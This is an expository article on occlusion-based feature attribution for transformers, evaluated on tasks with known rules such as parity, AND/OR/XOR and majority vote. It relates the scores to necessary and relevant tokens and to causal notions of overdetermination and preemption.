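# Testing occlusion explanations on tasks and transformers whose rules are known

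## Occlusion and tasks whose rules are known

Occlusion is a method for explaining a single answer of a machine-learning model. An experimenter changes one piece of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, the answer presumably depended on that piece. This is hard to check on ordinary data, because the experimenter would need to know beforehand which pieces the answer depended on. Tasks with an explicit rule, such as adding two numbers or deciding whether brackets match, avoid this problem because the rule fixes the correct answer for every possible input. The experimenter can use the rule to work out what an answer depends on and compare the result with the occlusion scores.

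### What goes into a transformer and what comes out

The models are transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, each from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In language models most tokens are fragments of words, but designers can choose other units. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which is 36 tokens long if each character is a token and 7 if each word is. In the tasks below, each token is one bit, digit, bracket or letter.

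The network turns each token into a vector of numbers and usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without some signal of position, the network would lose the order of the tokens. Attention layers then mix information between positions by giving each position a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can attend to. The last layer outputs probabilities, one for each possible next token if the transformer continues text, or one for each class, such as "even" and "odd", if it classifies.

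An explanation needs a target, the part of this output that it explains. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) points out that each token in generated text is a separate prediction with its own explanation. For a sum, the target could be the last digit or the whole number, and these may depend on different input digits.

### The occlusion formula

An attribution is a list of scores, one for each input token, each meant to express how much that token mattered to the target. "Mattered" is vague, and Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trace part of the trouble in the field to the lack of any agreed definition. Occlusion at least gives the word a definite meaning. Write x for the input and f(x) for the number under explanation, say the probability of the answer that the model gave. Then

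score of token i = f(x) − f(x with token i replaced).

A score of zero means the replacement made no difference. A positive score means the answer lost support, and a negative score means it gained support.

Occlusion was first used on images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded how an image classifier's output changed. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top guess became "tennis ball" when the dog's ball was still visible. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the method to text by erasing words from film reviews and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores because erasing them made the correct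 label more likely. For example, "bonehead" scored −0.82 in the positive phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

Occlusion is still in everyday use. Interpreto, the software library that Poché and colleagues describe, includes it among four methods that change the input. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form for language models, where the target is a quantity such as the log-probability of a generated token. If each token gets one replacement, occlusion needs one extra run of the model per input token.

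### What to put in the token's place

The formula leaves the replacement open, and the choice matters a good deal. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods differ only in how they remove parts of the input, which behaviour of the model they measure and how they summarise the effect. They list more than a dozen ways to remove input. Several, such as blurring, make sense only for images, but five kinds of replacement carry over naturally to short sequences of symbols: the flipped value, a fixed value, a mask symbol, a random draw and nothing (deletion).

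A three-token example separates most of them. The task is to say whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s. The string 101 has two, so the answer is "even". If a model follows this rule perfectly and f is the probability it gives to "even", then f(101) = 1.

| Replacement | Inputs tried | Scores of the three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped value | 001, 111, 100 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Fixed value 0 | 001, 101, 100 | 1, 0, 1 |
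| Fixed value 1 | 101, 111, 101 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Random draw (fair coin) | original or flipped bit, equally often | ½, ½, ½ on average |
| Deletion | 01, 11, 10 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Mask symbol | ?01, 1?1, 10? | not settled by the rule |

All six rows concern the same model and the same answer. All three bits matter under the rule, but only the flip gives each of them the full score. The fixed value 0 misses the middle bit because that bit is already 0, so the "occluded" input is the same as the original. The fixed value 1 misses the other two bits for the same reason. A random draw picks the original value half the time, which halves the average score, and with one draw per token it can miss any of the bits. Deletion agrees with the fixed value 0 here only because dropping a 0 and keeping a 0 leave the same number of 1s. The two methods differ in an addition problem, since deleting a digit can move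 its neighbours into other columns.

The rule covers only strings of 0s and 1s, so it doesn't specify how a model should treat the question marks in the mask row. One model might count the 1s and skip everything else, which gives scores of 1, 0, 1. Another might return even odds whenever a question mark appears, which gives ½, ½, ½. Both could be correct on every string of 0s and 1s. The mask scores therefore depend on how the model handles question marks, which its competence at the task does not determine.

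Papers disagree on whether this drawback is acceptable. *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (2022) recommends a character that never occurs in the data, arguing that a familiar one would add unwanted information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) goes further and holds that a mask token removes a word's meaning without making the input abnormal. Measurements by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, are evidence against that as a general claim. They altered film-review sentences and counted an altered sentence as abnormal if the model found it less probable than 99 percent of the originals. For a general instruction-following version of the language model Gemma-2b, mask tokens made at least 93 percent of the sentences abnormal, and deletion made between 20 and 81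 percent abnormal, depending on which attribution method had picked the words. For a version with extra training on the reviews, the figures stayed below 3 percent. They replaced between a tenth and half of the words at a time, so a single mask would presumably have less effect, but the gap between the two versions shows that whether masking makes an input abnormal depends on the model.

Deleting a token also shifts the positions of later tokens and may change how the text is split into tokens, which is why *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids deletion. It instead leaves the token in place and stops the other positions from attending to it. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test, this method also produced abnormal inputs in 63 to 81 percent of cases for the general model.

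Flipping a bit avoids these problems because the changed input is also a legitimate input with its own correct answer. But a digit has nine other values, where a bit has only one. One option, which Covert and colleagues find in a version of the explanation method LIME, is to draw one of the other values at random. Another, exhaustive occlusion, is to try them all and flag the token if any of them changes the output. On a ten-digit input, this takes 90 runs besides the original one.

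### Why ordinary text has no answer key

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, has a debugging exercise in which a language model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Suppose occlusion gives "cabinets" a high score and "key" a low one. The example alone doesn't show whether the method has failed. The scores may be wrong, since the verb should agree with "key", or they may be right, and the model matched the verb to the nearest noun, which would explain its mistake.

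*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the true explanation on real data ill-defined, because nobody knows in advance what a trained network relies on. If a species of bird appears only in front of trees, a classifier may rely on the trees, and an outline of the bird is then the wrong standard for judging an explanation. Human annotations of text have the same weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that even attribution methods that do well on other measures often miss the words people marked as evidence in a set of language tasks. The methods could be at fault, or the models could be using other words. Looking for a consensus among several methods does not help either, since they can give inconsistent scores for the same input, as *AttributionLab* (2023) notes.

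The usual test of an explanation is to remove the tokens with the highest scores and see whether the output changes more than it does when other tokens are removed. This is a partial check on gradient-based methods, but it is nearly circular for occlusion, which itself scores tokens by removing them and measuring the change in output. Bau Lab's page lists this removal test as "ground truth", which would make occlusion correct almost by definition. If the model handles text with missing tokens badly, both occlusion and the test will probably give misleading results.

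Researchers have built partial answer keys for natural text. Some rely on grammar. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that in tasks such as subject-verb agreement, the syntax usually allows annotators to mark the right words. Others plant a word that gives away the label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and then check whether the explanation scores it near the top. The second approach is stronger because it establishes something about the model, but it reveals little about how the model uses the rest of the sentence.

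### How a rule supplies the key

When a task's rule is known, we can use it to work out the correct answer for any changed input. The correct answer for 101 is "even", and changing any one bit gives 001, 111 or 100, for which the correct answer is "odd". We therefore know, without running a model, that changing any single bit of 101 changes the correct answer. Three bits allow only eight inputs, so we can list them all. For longer inputs, a short argument from the rule usually replaces the list.

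Other answer keys come from experiments on the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) starts from an earlier benchmark of artificial birds, in which the true importance of a part, such as the wings, is the model's output with the part minus its output without it. This is the occlusion formula, with the part removed cleanly instead of covered by a grey patch. Such a key is useful for judging other methods and exposing bad replacements, but occlusion with the same clean removal would match it whatever the model computed. A rule can also identify tokens that matter only in combination with others. This makes it possible to distinguish necessary tokens, which can change the answer when changed alone, from relevant tokens, which may affect it only together with others.

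Four families of tasks supply the rules.

The three-bit example used the parity task, in which the input is a string of bits and the answer is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) gives the sample input 01101100, for which the answer is "Even". The sensitivity of parity is the number of positions whose flip changes the output. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so the sensitivity equals the length of the string (*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, 2026).

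In the addition task, the input is two numbers written as digits and the output is their sum. Replacing the 1 in 999 + 1 with a 0 changes the sum from 1000 to 999, so this one token affects every digit of the answer through the carries. But the last digit of the sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

Bracket matching is the task of deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) gives the rule for one type of bracket using a running count that goes up one for each opening bracket and down one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. So `(())` is balanced, but `())(` is not, although it also has two brackets of each kind.

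The last family consists of small programs. Weiss and colleagues designed a language, RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One of their programs reverses its input, turning "hey" into "yeh", and another counts how often each letter occurs, turning "hello" into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that converts such programs into the weights of a transformer. Small programs are an advantage for testing explanations, though nobody expects to write a full language model this way.

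### The question, and whose behaviour the key describes

On all these tasks, changing one token changes the whole correct answer for at least some inputs. Occlusion correctly identifies the tokens that matter if it gives a nonzero score to every token that the answer depends on under the rule, and zero to every other token. High sensitivity seems helpful here, because if each single change alters the answer, a method that tries single changes should find all the tokens that matter, provided that each replacement differs from the original token and the model can handle the changed input.

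The key describes a model only if the model computes the rule. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the ground truth of the process that generated the data from the ground truth of the model, and they hold that an explanation should match the second. For example, a model that reads only the first seven bits of an eight-bit string gets parity right half the time on random strings. A score of zero for the last bit correctly describes this model, even though it differs from the key.

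A trained transformer may not follow the rule that defines its task. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) cites evidence that transformers tend to learn functions that do not depend strongly on many input bits, and *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer with one layer cannot compute parity, though one with four layers can. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about benchmarks that derive their answer keys from artificial data and then train an imperfect model on that data. They therefore build the networks by hand for most of their tests on tabular data, so that a wrong score reflects an error in the explanation method rather than in the training.

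## What it means for an answer to depend on a token

Suppose for now that a model computes its rule without error, so any mismatch between the occlusion scores and the answer key comes from occlusion itself. The key still needs a definition of dependence. If an answer depends on a token only when changing that token alone changes the answer, the definition can miss tokens that matter jointly. For example, the AND of two bits is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. On the input 00, flipping either bit alone leaves the answer at 0, so occlusion gives both bits a score of zero. But flipping both changes the answer to 1, so it would be odd to conclude that the answer depends on neither.

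### Sufficient sets

In logic-based explanation, a set of tokens is sufficient if keeping those tokens at their present values fixes the answer, whatever the other tokens are. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. On 00, each bit alone is a minimal sufficient set, because 0 AND anything is 0.

*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) uses these sets to define several grades of dependence. For a given input, a token is necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, and relevant if it belongs to at least one. Usefulness is a property of the rule as a whole. A token is useful if changing it alone changes the answer on at least one possible input. A weaker notion concerns only the program that carries out the rule. The program reads a token if it looks up the token's value on at least one input.

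Every necessary token is relevant, and every relevant token is useful. The first claim needs only the existence of a minimal sufficient set. The set of all tokens is sufficient, and removing tokens until no more can be removed without losing sufficiency leaves a minimal sufficient set. A necessary token belongs to every minimal sufficient set, so it belongs to at least one.

For the second step, let i be a token in a minimal sufficient set S. Because S is minimal, it is not sufficient without i, so some input y agrees with the original on the rest of S but has a different answer. Changing token i in y back to its original value gives an input that agrees with the original on all of S and so has the original answer. This input differs from y only at i, so i is useful. The program must also read every useful token, since otherwise it would give the same output on two inputs that differ only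 there.

The tasks AND, OR and XOR show how much these notions differ. XOR is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Both bits are useful in every row below, and any program for these tasks has to read both. The input 01 is the mirror image of 10.

| Task and input | Answer | Minimal sufficient sets | Necessary | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, 11 | 1 | {1st, 2nd} | both | both |
| AND, 10 | 0 | {2nd} | 2nd | 2nd |
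| AND, 00 | 0 | {1st}, {2nd} | neither | both |
| OR, 00 | 0 | {1st, 2nd} | both | both |
| OR, 10 | 1 | {1st} | 1st | 1st |
| OR, 11 | 1 | {1st}, {2nd} | neither | both |
| XOR, any input | 0 or 1 | {1st, 2nd} | both | both |

Capdevielle and Cifuentes have a five-bit example in which all the notions differ. Their formula simplifies to a rule with two cases. If bit 2 is 0, the answer is 1 when bit 3 or bit 4 is 1, and if bit 2 is 1, the answer is 1 when bits 4 and 5 are both 1. On the input 00110 the answer is 1, and the minimal sufficient sets of bits are {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Bit 2 is therefore necessary, while bits 3 and 4 are relevant but not necessary. Bit 5 is useful but not relevant here, because it only matters when bit 2 is 1. Bit 1 is not useful, because its two appearances in the formula cancel out, but a program that evaluates the formula as written still reads it.

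### What exhaustive occlusion finds

On a model that computes the rule, the tokens that exhaustive occlusion flags are exactly the necessary ones.

To see why, let R be the set of all tokens except token i. Occlusion flags i when some new value of i changes the answer while R stays fixed, that is, when R is not sufficient. If R is sufficient, then some subset of R is a minimal sufficient set. That subset doesn't contain i, so i is not necessary. If R is not sufficient, then no subset of R is sufficient either, because holding fewer tokens fixed only allows more inputs. Every sufficient set must then contain i, so i is necessary.

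If relevant tokens are the ones to recover, two consequences follow. Every flagged token is relevant, so precision is 1 (when nothing is flagged, precision is 0 divided by 0, and counting it as 1 is a convention). And

recall = number of necessary tokens / number of relevant tokens.

On 00110 in the five-bit example, only flipping bit 2 changes the answer, so recall is 1/3. Flipping a bit tries its only alternative, but a digit can have several, so an occlusion that tries just one allowed value can flag fewer tokens than one that tries them all. It can never flag more, so its precision stays at 1 while its recall may drop.

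The shortfall can be large. In a ten-bit AND, each 0 in the input is a sufficient set on its own, so if there are two or more 0s, all of them are relevant but none is necessary. Recall is 100% on the 11 inputs with at most one 0 and 0% on the other 1,013.

Occlusion takes little compute partly because it tests for necessity, which is easier to check than relevance. Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that necessity can be checked efficiently even in neural networks, at least when the inputs are bits, while relevance is hard to detect in general. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) recounts earlier results showing that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. NP-hard means, roughly, that the running time of every known method explodes as the problem grows.

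### Sensitivity

By the proof above, the sensitivity of a string of bits is its number of necessary tokens. A rule's average sensitivity is the average of this number over all possible inputs. For a two-bit AND, the sensitivities of 11, 10, 01 and 00 are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the average is 1. OR has the same average, and XOR has an average of 2. For a ten-bit AND, the average is 20/1,024, or about 0.02.

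Capdevielle and Cifuentes also propose scoring each feature by the number of inputs on which changing it changes the answer. When the features are bits, dividing each score by the total number of inputs and adding the results over all positions gives the average sensitivity.

If every flip changes the answer, every token is necessary and recall must be 1. Recall can also be perfect when sensitivity is low. A rule that copies the first bit of a long string has a sensitivity of 1 on every input, and occlusion still has perfect recall because only one token is relevant. Recall drops when fewer tokens are necessary than relevant.

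### Why deletion is different

The proof compares the original input with inputs that differ from it only at the token being tested. Deleting the token shifts the later tokens, so it doesn't produce such an input and can flag an irrelevant token as relevant.

If the task is to report the third bit of a string, the answer for 0010 is 1, and only the third bit is relevant. Deleting the first bit leaves 010, whose third bit is 0, so the answer changes. Deleting the second or third bit also changes the answer to 0. Deletion therefore flags three tokens, two of which are irrelevant, so its precision is 1/3. Flipping each bit in turn would flag only the third.

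Deletion can also miss necessary tokens. If the task is to say whether a string contains a 1, all three bits of 000 are necessary, since flipping any of them changes the answer to "yes". But deleting one leaves 00, and the answer is still "no". Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, prove more generally that if deletions can never change an input's class, a test that deletes everything outside the explanation accepts any explanation, even an empty one.

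They also show that variable input length can make sufficient explanations impossible. If explanations are pieces of text and an explanation must hold for every text that contains it, "great" cannot be a sufficient explanation for a positive review, even when it is the whole review, because "not great" contains it and is negative. In SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences and phrases, 21 percent of the entries appear inside a longer entry with the opposite label. Such pairs are common there because many entries are phrases cut from longer ones. The problem doesn't arise when all inputs have the same length and each position is treated as a separate feature, because the complete input is then always sufficient.

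### Targets and ties

The answer key also depends on which part of the output is the target. For example, a program might output two bits, the AND of its inputs followed by their XOR. Given 00, it outputs 00. Neither input is necessary for the AND bit, but both are necessary for the XOR bit. Both are therefore necessary for the whole output, which changes whenever either bit changes.

Relevant tokens don't combine this way, because a token can be relevant to one output bit but not to the whole output. If we replace the XOR with a copy of the first input bit, then on 00 the second input bit is relevant to the AND but not to the whole output. When the first input bit is 0, both output bits are 0 whatever the second input bit is. Recall is 0 for the AND bit and 1 for the whole output on the same input, so a recall figure means little unless we also state the target.

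The recall also depends on how it is averaged. For a two-bit AND, computing recall per input and averaging over the four inputs gives 3/4. Pooling the tokens from all four inputs first gives 4 necessary tokens out of 6 relevant ones, or 2/3.

Recall and precision require a yes-or-no decision for each token. On a perfect model, any nonzero score can count as a yes, but in a trained network almost any change moves the probabilities a little, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold. A common alternative is to rank the tokens. If two tokens are relevant, the experimenter takes the two with the highest scores and counts how many of them are relevant. The result then depends on how the software breaks ties. In a three-bit AND, the two 0s are the relevant tokens in both 001 and 100, but occlusion gives all three tokens of each input a score of zero. If ties go to the leftmost token, the top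 two are both relevant on 001, but only one of them is on 100. If ties are broken at random, 2/3 of the top two are relevant on average. The rate at which a relevant token outscores an irrelevant one, counting a tie as half, is 0.5. Recall with a threshold above zero is 0.

On XOR, only recall can separate a good method from a bad one, because every token is relevant. Any method that flags at least one token has a precision of 1, and there are no irrelevant tokens for a ranking to place below the relevant ones.

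### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation call the pattern of 00 under AND overdetermination. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Under the usual but-for test, something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. The bottle would still have broken if only Suzy or only Billy had thrown, so by this test neither throw was a cause.

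Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, defines the test formally. A variable passes if setting it to at least one of its other allowed values undoes the outcome. For input tokens this is exhaustive occlusion, so occlusion misses the same causes as the test. Dyrkolbotn finds the test hard to fault when it identifies a cause, but says it recognises too few. This matches the precision of 1 and the incomplete recall above.

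In legal theory, the NESS test fixes this problem by defining a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. This is equivalent to the definition of a relevant token, because if removing a token from a sufficient set makes it insufficient, the token must remain when the set is reduced to a minimal one.

Dyrkolbotn objects to the repair with a poisoning case. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose is the only minimal sufficient set and Jane's isn't relevant. But if Julie's only alternative was half a lethal dose, Jane's half ensures a lethal total whichever dose Julie gives, so both are relevant. Dyrkolbotn finds it strange that the relevance of Jane's dose should depend on options Julie didn't take. The objection is weaker for tokens, because a task fixes the allowed values in advance. Still, restricting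 the vocabulary, say to even digits, can change which tokens are relevant.

In preemption, one cause produces the effect before another can. Suzy's rock shatters a bottle, and a moment later Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle stood. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. The but-for test doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause, though, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it.

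Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a bank that checks the credit scores of men only and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. It would also have rejected a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. Intuitively, the bank rejected her because of her gender, since it never looked at her credit.

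The bank computes AND on two bits, one for "male" and one for "good credit", and Alice is the input 00. A second bank could check credit first and check gender only if the credit is good. It would make the same decision on every application, but Alice's credit would now be the reason for her rejection. No method that looks only at inputs and outputs can tell these banks apart, whether it changes one token or several. Relevance can't either, because it counts both facts in both banks. An answer key based on relevant tokens therefore shows which tokens could have determined the answer, but not which of them the program acted on.

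### Causes that ablation misses

The same difficulty arises inside neural networks. To find which parts of a network produce a behaviour, researchers often use ablation. They disable one part, or replace its activity with its activity on another input, and see how the output changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this systematically lowers recall, the share of the relevant parts that are found. Suppose either of two neurons alone can push a third close to its maximum activity. The third is then only slightly more active with both than with one, so ablating either has little effect, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

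Preemption occurs in language models. Mueller cites studies of backup heads, attention components that become influential after researchers disable others. Mueller says ablation would find the component that normally performs the function but miss the backup until the first one is disabled. That holds if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, but if it makes up for all of it, the output stays the same and ablating the first component doesn't reveal its role either.

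There is less evidence for full overdetermination. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, they usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. But redundancy in general is common, since researchers can often remove large parts of a trained network with little loss of performance.

Mueller also answers two objections. The first is that losing a little recall is acceptable when there are many parts to search. Mueller replies that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the search would miss those kinds in particular. The second is that partial effects should still be visible because networks have continuous outputs. But redundant causes can have very small effects when tested one at a time, and researchers normally treat effects below a cutoff as absent.

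To catch more of these cases without testing every combination, Mueller recommends adding activity as well as removing it. The equivalent for tokens is to start from an input with a different answer and insert one token from the original. For OR on 11, inserting either 1 into 00 changes the answer, so insertion finds both tokens that occlusion misses. For AND on 11, insertion finds neither token, but occlusion finds both. Even together, the two tests miss all three relevant bits in a majority vote on 111, because removing one 1 leaves a majority and adding one 1 to 000 doesn't create one.

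Mueller's second warning is that if one event causally depends on a second, and the second on a third, the first may not depend on the third. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards her, and survives because she ducked, but she would also have survived had there been no boulder. The same can happen in a program that computes the XOR of two bits and then XORs the result with the second bit again. The intermediate result depends on the second bit, and the output depends on the intermediate result, but the output is simply the first bit. An experimenter who traced the second bit through the program would see that it affects the intermediate result and could wrongly conclude that it affects the answer.

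### Degrees of responsibility

Some theories of causation use degrees instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In Chockler and Halpern's 2004 definition, which Urbaniak and colleagues summarise, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. A necessary token has k = 0 and a responsibility of 1. When AND is applied to 00, one bit has to change before the answer depends on the other, so each bit has a responsibility of 1/2.

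In a majority vote of five bits, each 1 in 11100 has a responsibility of 1, because the vote is as close as possible. Each 1 has a responsibility of 1/2 in 11110 and 1/3 in 11111. Occlusion gives zero to every bit in the last two strings. The drawback of responsibility is that finding k requires searching over sets of tokens, and the number of sets doubles with each token added.

Urbaniak and colleagues propose sampling instead of an exhaustive search. Their method, probabilistic causal impact, repeatedly picks a random set of suspects that includes the candidate cause, and may also hold some intermediate steps of the process at their actual values. It then runs a causal model of the process twice, once with the suspects at their actual values and once with them changed. For yes-or-no outcomes, a draw counts towards the candidate if the first run reproduces the actual outcome and the second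 doesn't.

This method can detect relevant tokens that occlusion misses. For AND on 00, suppose the suspects are the first bit, the second bit or both, with equal probability, and the method flips whichever are chosen. Only flipping both changes the answer, so each bit scores 1/3, while occlusion gives each zero. On 10, the second bit is necessary and the first is irrelevant. The first scores 0, but the second still scores only 1/3, because the answer changes when it flips alone but not when both bits flip. In this setting, the score therefore doesn't distinguish a token that can change the answer alone from one that can change it only together with another token.

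Holding intermediate steps fixed deals with preemption. In a version of the bank where decisions are partly random, changing only Alice's gender would have got her the loan with probability 0.045, and changing only her credit with probability 0.180, which is the reverse of the intuitive order. Probabilistic causal impact also ranks credit above gender if it only changes suspects, with scores of 0.240 and 0.210. If some of the draws also hold fixed whether she failed a credit check, the scores become 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit. This requires a model of the bank's internal steps, which a list of applications and decisions doesn't provide.

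The method's main test against known answers is an artificial model whose outcome is the sum of several parts. One part is linear, another is the larger of two terms, so that one can stand in for the other, and a third has a gate that can switch it off. A further variable has no effect and serves as a control. Urbaniak and colleagues report that all ten of their checks on these patterns matched the predictions of the theory of causation, including a near-zero score for the gated variable when its gate is closed. But they had considered twelve claims, and they relabeled the two that failed to clear the noise threshold as "diagnostics" and did not count them. One of these was that the gated variable's score rises when the gate opens. The estimated rise was 0.139, with a 95 percent interval from −0.081 to 0.365. The ten passes are decent evidence that the scores go in the right direction on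 familiar patterns, but weaker evidence about the size of the scores.

Sampling lets such methods handle more variables. In another benchmark, exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while the sampling method identified the right causes more than 85 percent of the time with up to about 60 variables. That would cover many of the short synthetic tasks, though most prompts to a language model are much longer.

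### Redundant context in language models

Language models often receive the same information twice, for example when a prompt includes several documents on one subject. The model may also have learned the information in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this second kind of redundancy in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from material they used to train the models further and three from material they held back. They applied four attribution methods to three open models before and after this training.

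The rankings of the passages changed considerably. Agreement between the two versions of a model ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. For AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.47. AttriBoT and the two other methods that score passages using the probability of the response tended to give lower scores after the training. Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had seen in training, but no method did much better than guessing.

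They conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the model already has the knowledge. The results allow a milder reading, because further training produces a different model, whose answer may no longer depend on a passage it depended on before. If the model now gives the same answer whatever the prompt contains, then the empty set of tokens is sufficient and no passage is relevant, so a score of zero is correct. The passage looks like a missed cause only if we treat the knowledge in the weights as something that could have been absent. Even so, a low score doesn't show that a passage fails to support the answer, and someone who discards the passage because of its score may lose the evidence needed to check the answer.

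Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score called RISE, which measures how much information a piece of context gives about the output beyond what the rest of the context gives. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero in the ideal case, and they count this as an advantage because repetition cannot inflate a score. The but-for test likewise gives no credit to either cause in a case of overdetermination. But this result doesn't match their introductory example, in which two people give a traveller the same directions. They say a good explanation should credit the first person and give the second almost no credit, while their formula would give neither any credit.

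The experiments don't settle whether RISE improves on occlusion. In a test on 30 examples with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, RISE and leave-one-out have identical results on both reported measures, including the margins of error.

### What would change the answer

Defenders of occlusion can reply that explanations should be judged against the necessary tokens, not the relevant ones. Someone who asks for an explanation often wants to know what would have changed the answer, and the necessary tokens are exactly those that could have changed it alone. A token that is relevant but not necessary doesn't help someone who can change only one token. On this view, occlusion is right to give both tokens of 00 a score of zero under AND, because changing either one alone leaves the answer at 0.

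Bassan and colleagues call a set of tokens a contrastive reason if some choice of new values for those tokens changes the answer. A token is necessary exactly when it forms a contrastive reason by itself. So if the user may change only one token, exhaustive occlusion lists every token whose replacement can change the answer, and no others.

The reply is weaker when the user may change more than one fact. Alice can't get a loan by changing either fact about herself alone, but she would get one if both were different. Occlusion returns an empty list for her, which someone could easily take to mean that nothing would have made a difference.

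Allowing larger changes leads back to the relevant tokens, because a token is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive reason, meaning one with no smaller part that can change the answer. If a token i is relevant, it belongs to some minimal sufficient set S. Without i, the rest of S no longer fixes the answer, so some change to i and the tokens outside S alters it. Changes outside S alone cannot alter it, since S is sufficient, so any minimal contrastive reason among these tokens must include i. The same argument works in the other direction, from contrastive reasons to sufficient sets. A user who is free to change several tokens at once therefore needs to know all the relevant ones, and exhaustive occlusion finds them all only when each is also necessary.

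## Parity: every flip changes the answer

Parity suits occlusion better than any other task. Flipping any bit adds or removes one 1 and changes the answer, so every bit is necessary on every input. If the model computes the rule, flip occlusion therefore has a recall of 1 on every string. A string's sensitivity equals its length, the highest value possible, which is why *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* calls parity, in a sense, the most sensitive function of bits.

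Most rules are less favourable to occlusion than parity is. For a majority vote of eleven bits, the formulas in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* give a sensitivity of 6 for the 924 strings that split 6–5. The other 1,124 strings have a sensitivity of 0, so occlusion finds none of their relevant bits.

If f is the probability of the model's own answer, every bit in a parity string scores 1. If f is always the probability of "odd", every bit scores 1 on odd strings and −1 on even ones. Either way, all the bits in a string get the same score, so ranking them is arbitrary, and a top-three list for 10110 could contain any three of its bits. The tie is correct, because the bits matter equally. But parity, like XOR, has no irrelevant tokens, so it can't be used to test whether occlusion leaves such tokens out of its explanations.

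Sparse parity counts the 1s in only m chosen positions. It has sensitivity m on every input, and flipping flags exactly those m positions. Deletion is less accurate because it shifts later bits into new positions. Suppose the rule counts positions 1, 2 and 4, so that 10110 has two 1s that count and the answer is "even". Deleting the third bit, which is irrelevant, moves the final 0 into position 4 and changes the answer. Deleting the second bit, which is necessary, doesn't change it. Deletion therefore flags positions 1, 3 and 4.

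### 10110 under each replacement

In ordinary parity, the answer for 10110 is "odd" because it has three 1s. The table shows what occlusion returns on a model that computes this rule.

| Replacement | Scores of the five bits | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped value | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Fixed value 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 3/5 |
| Fixed value 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2/5 |
| Deletion | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 3/5 |
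| One random bit | each 0 or 1 with equal chance | 1/2 on average |
| Average over both values | ½, ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 |

When occlusion replaces a bit with 0 or deletes it, recall is the share of 1s in the string. It is 0 for 00000, 1 for 11111, and 0.5 on average over random strings. For random strings of 100 bits, it lies between 0.4 and 0.6 about 96 percent of the time. Someone who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that the model ignores 0s.

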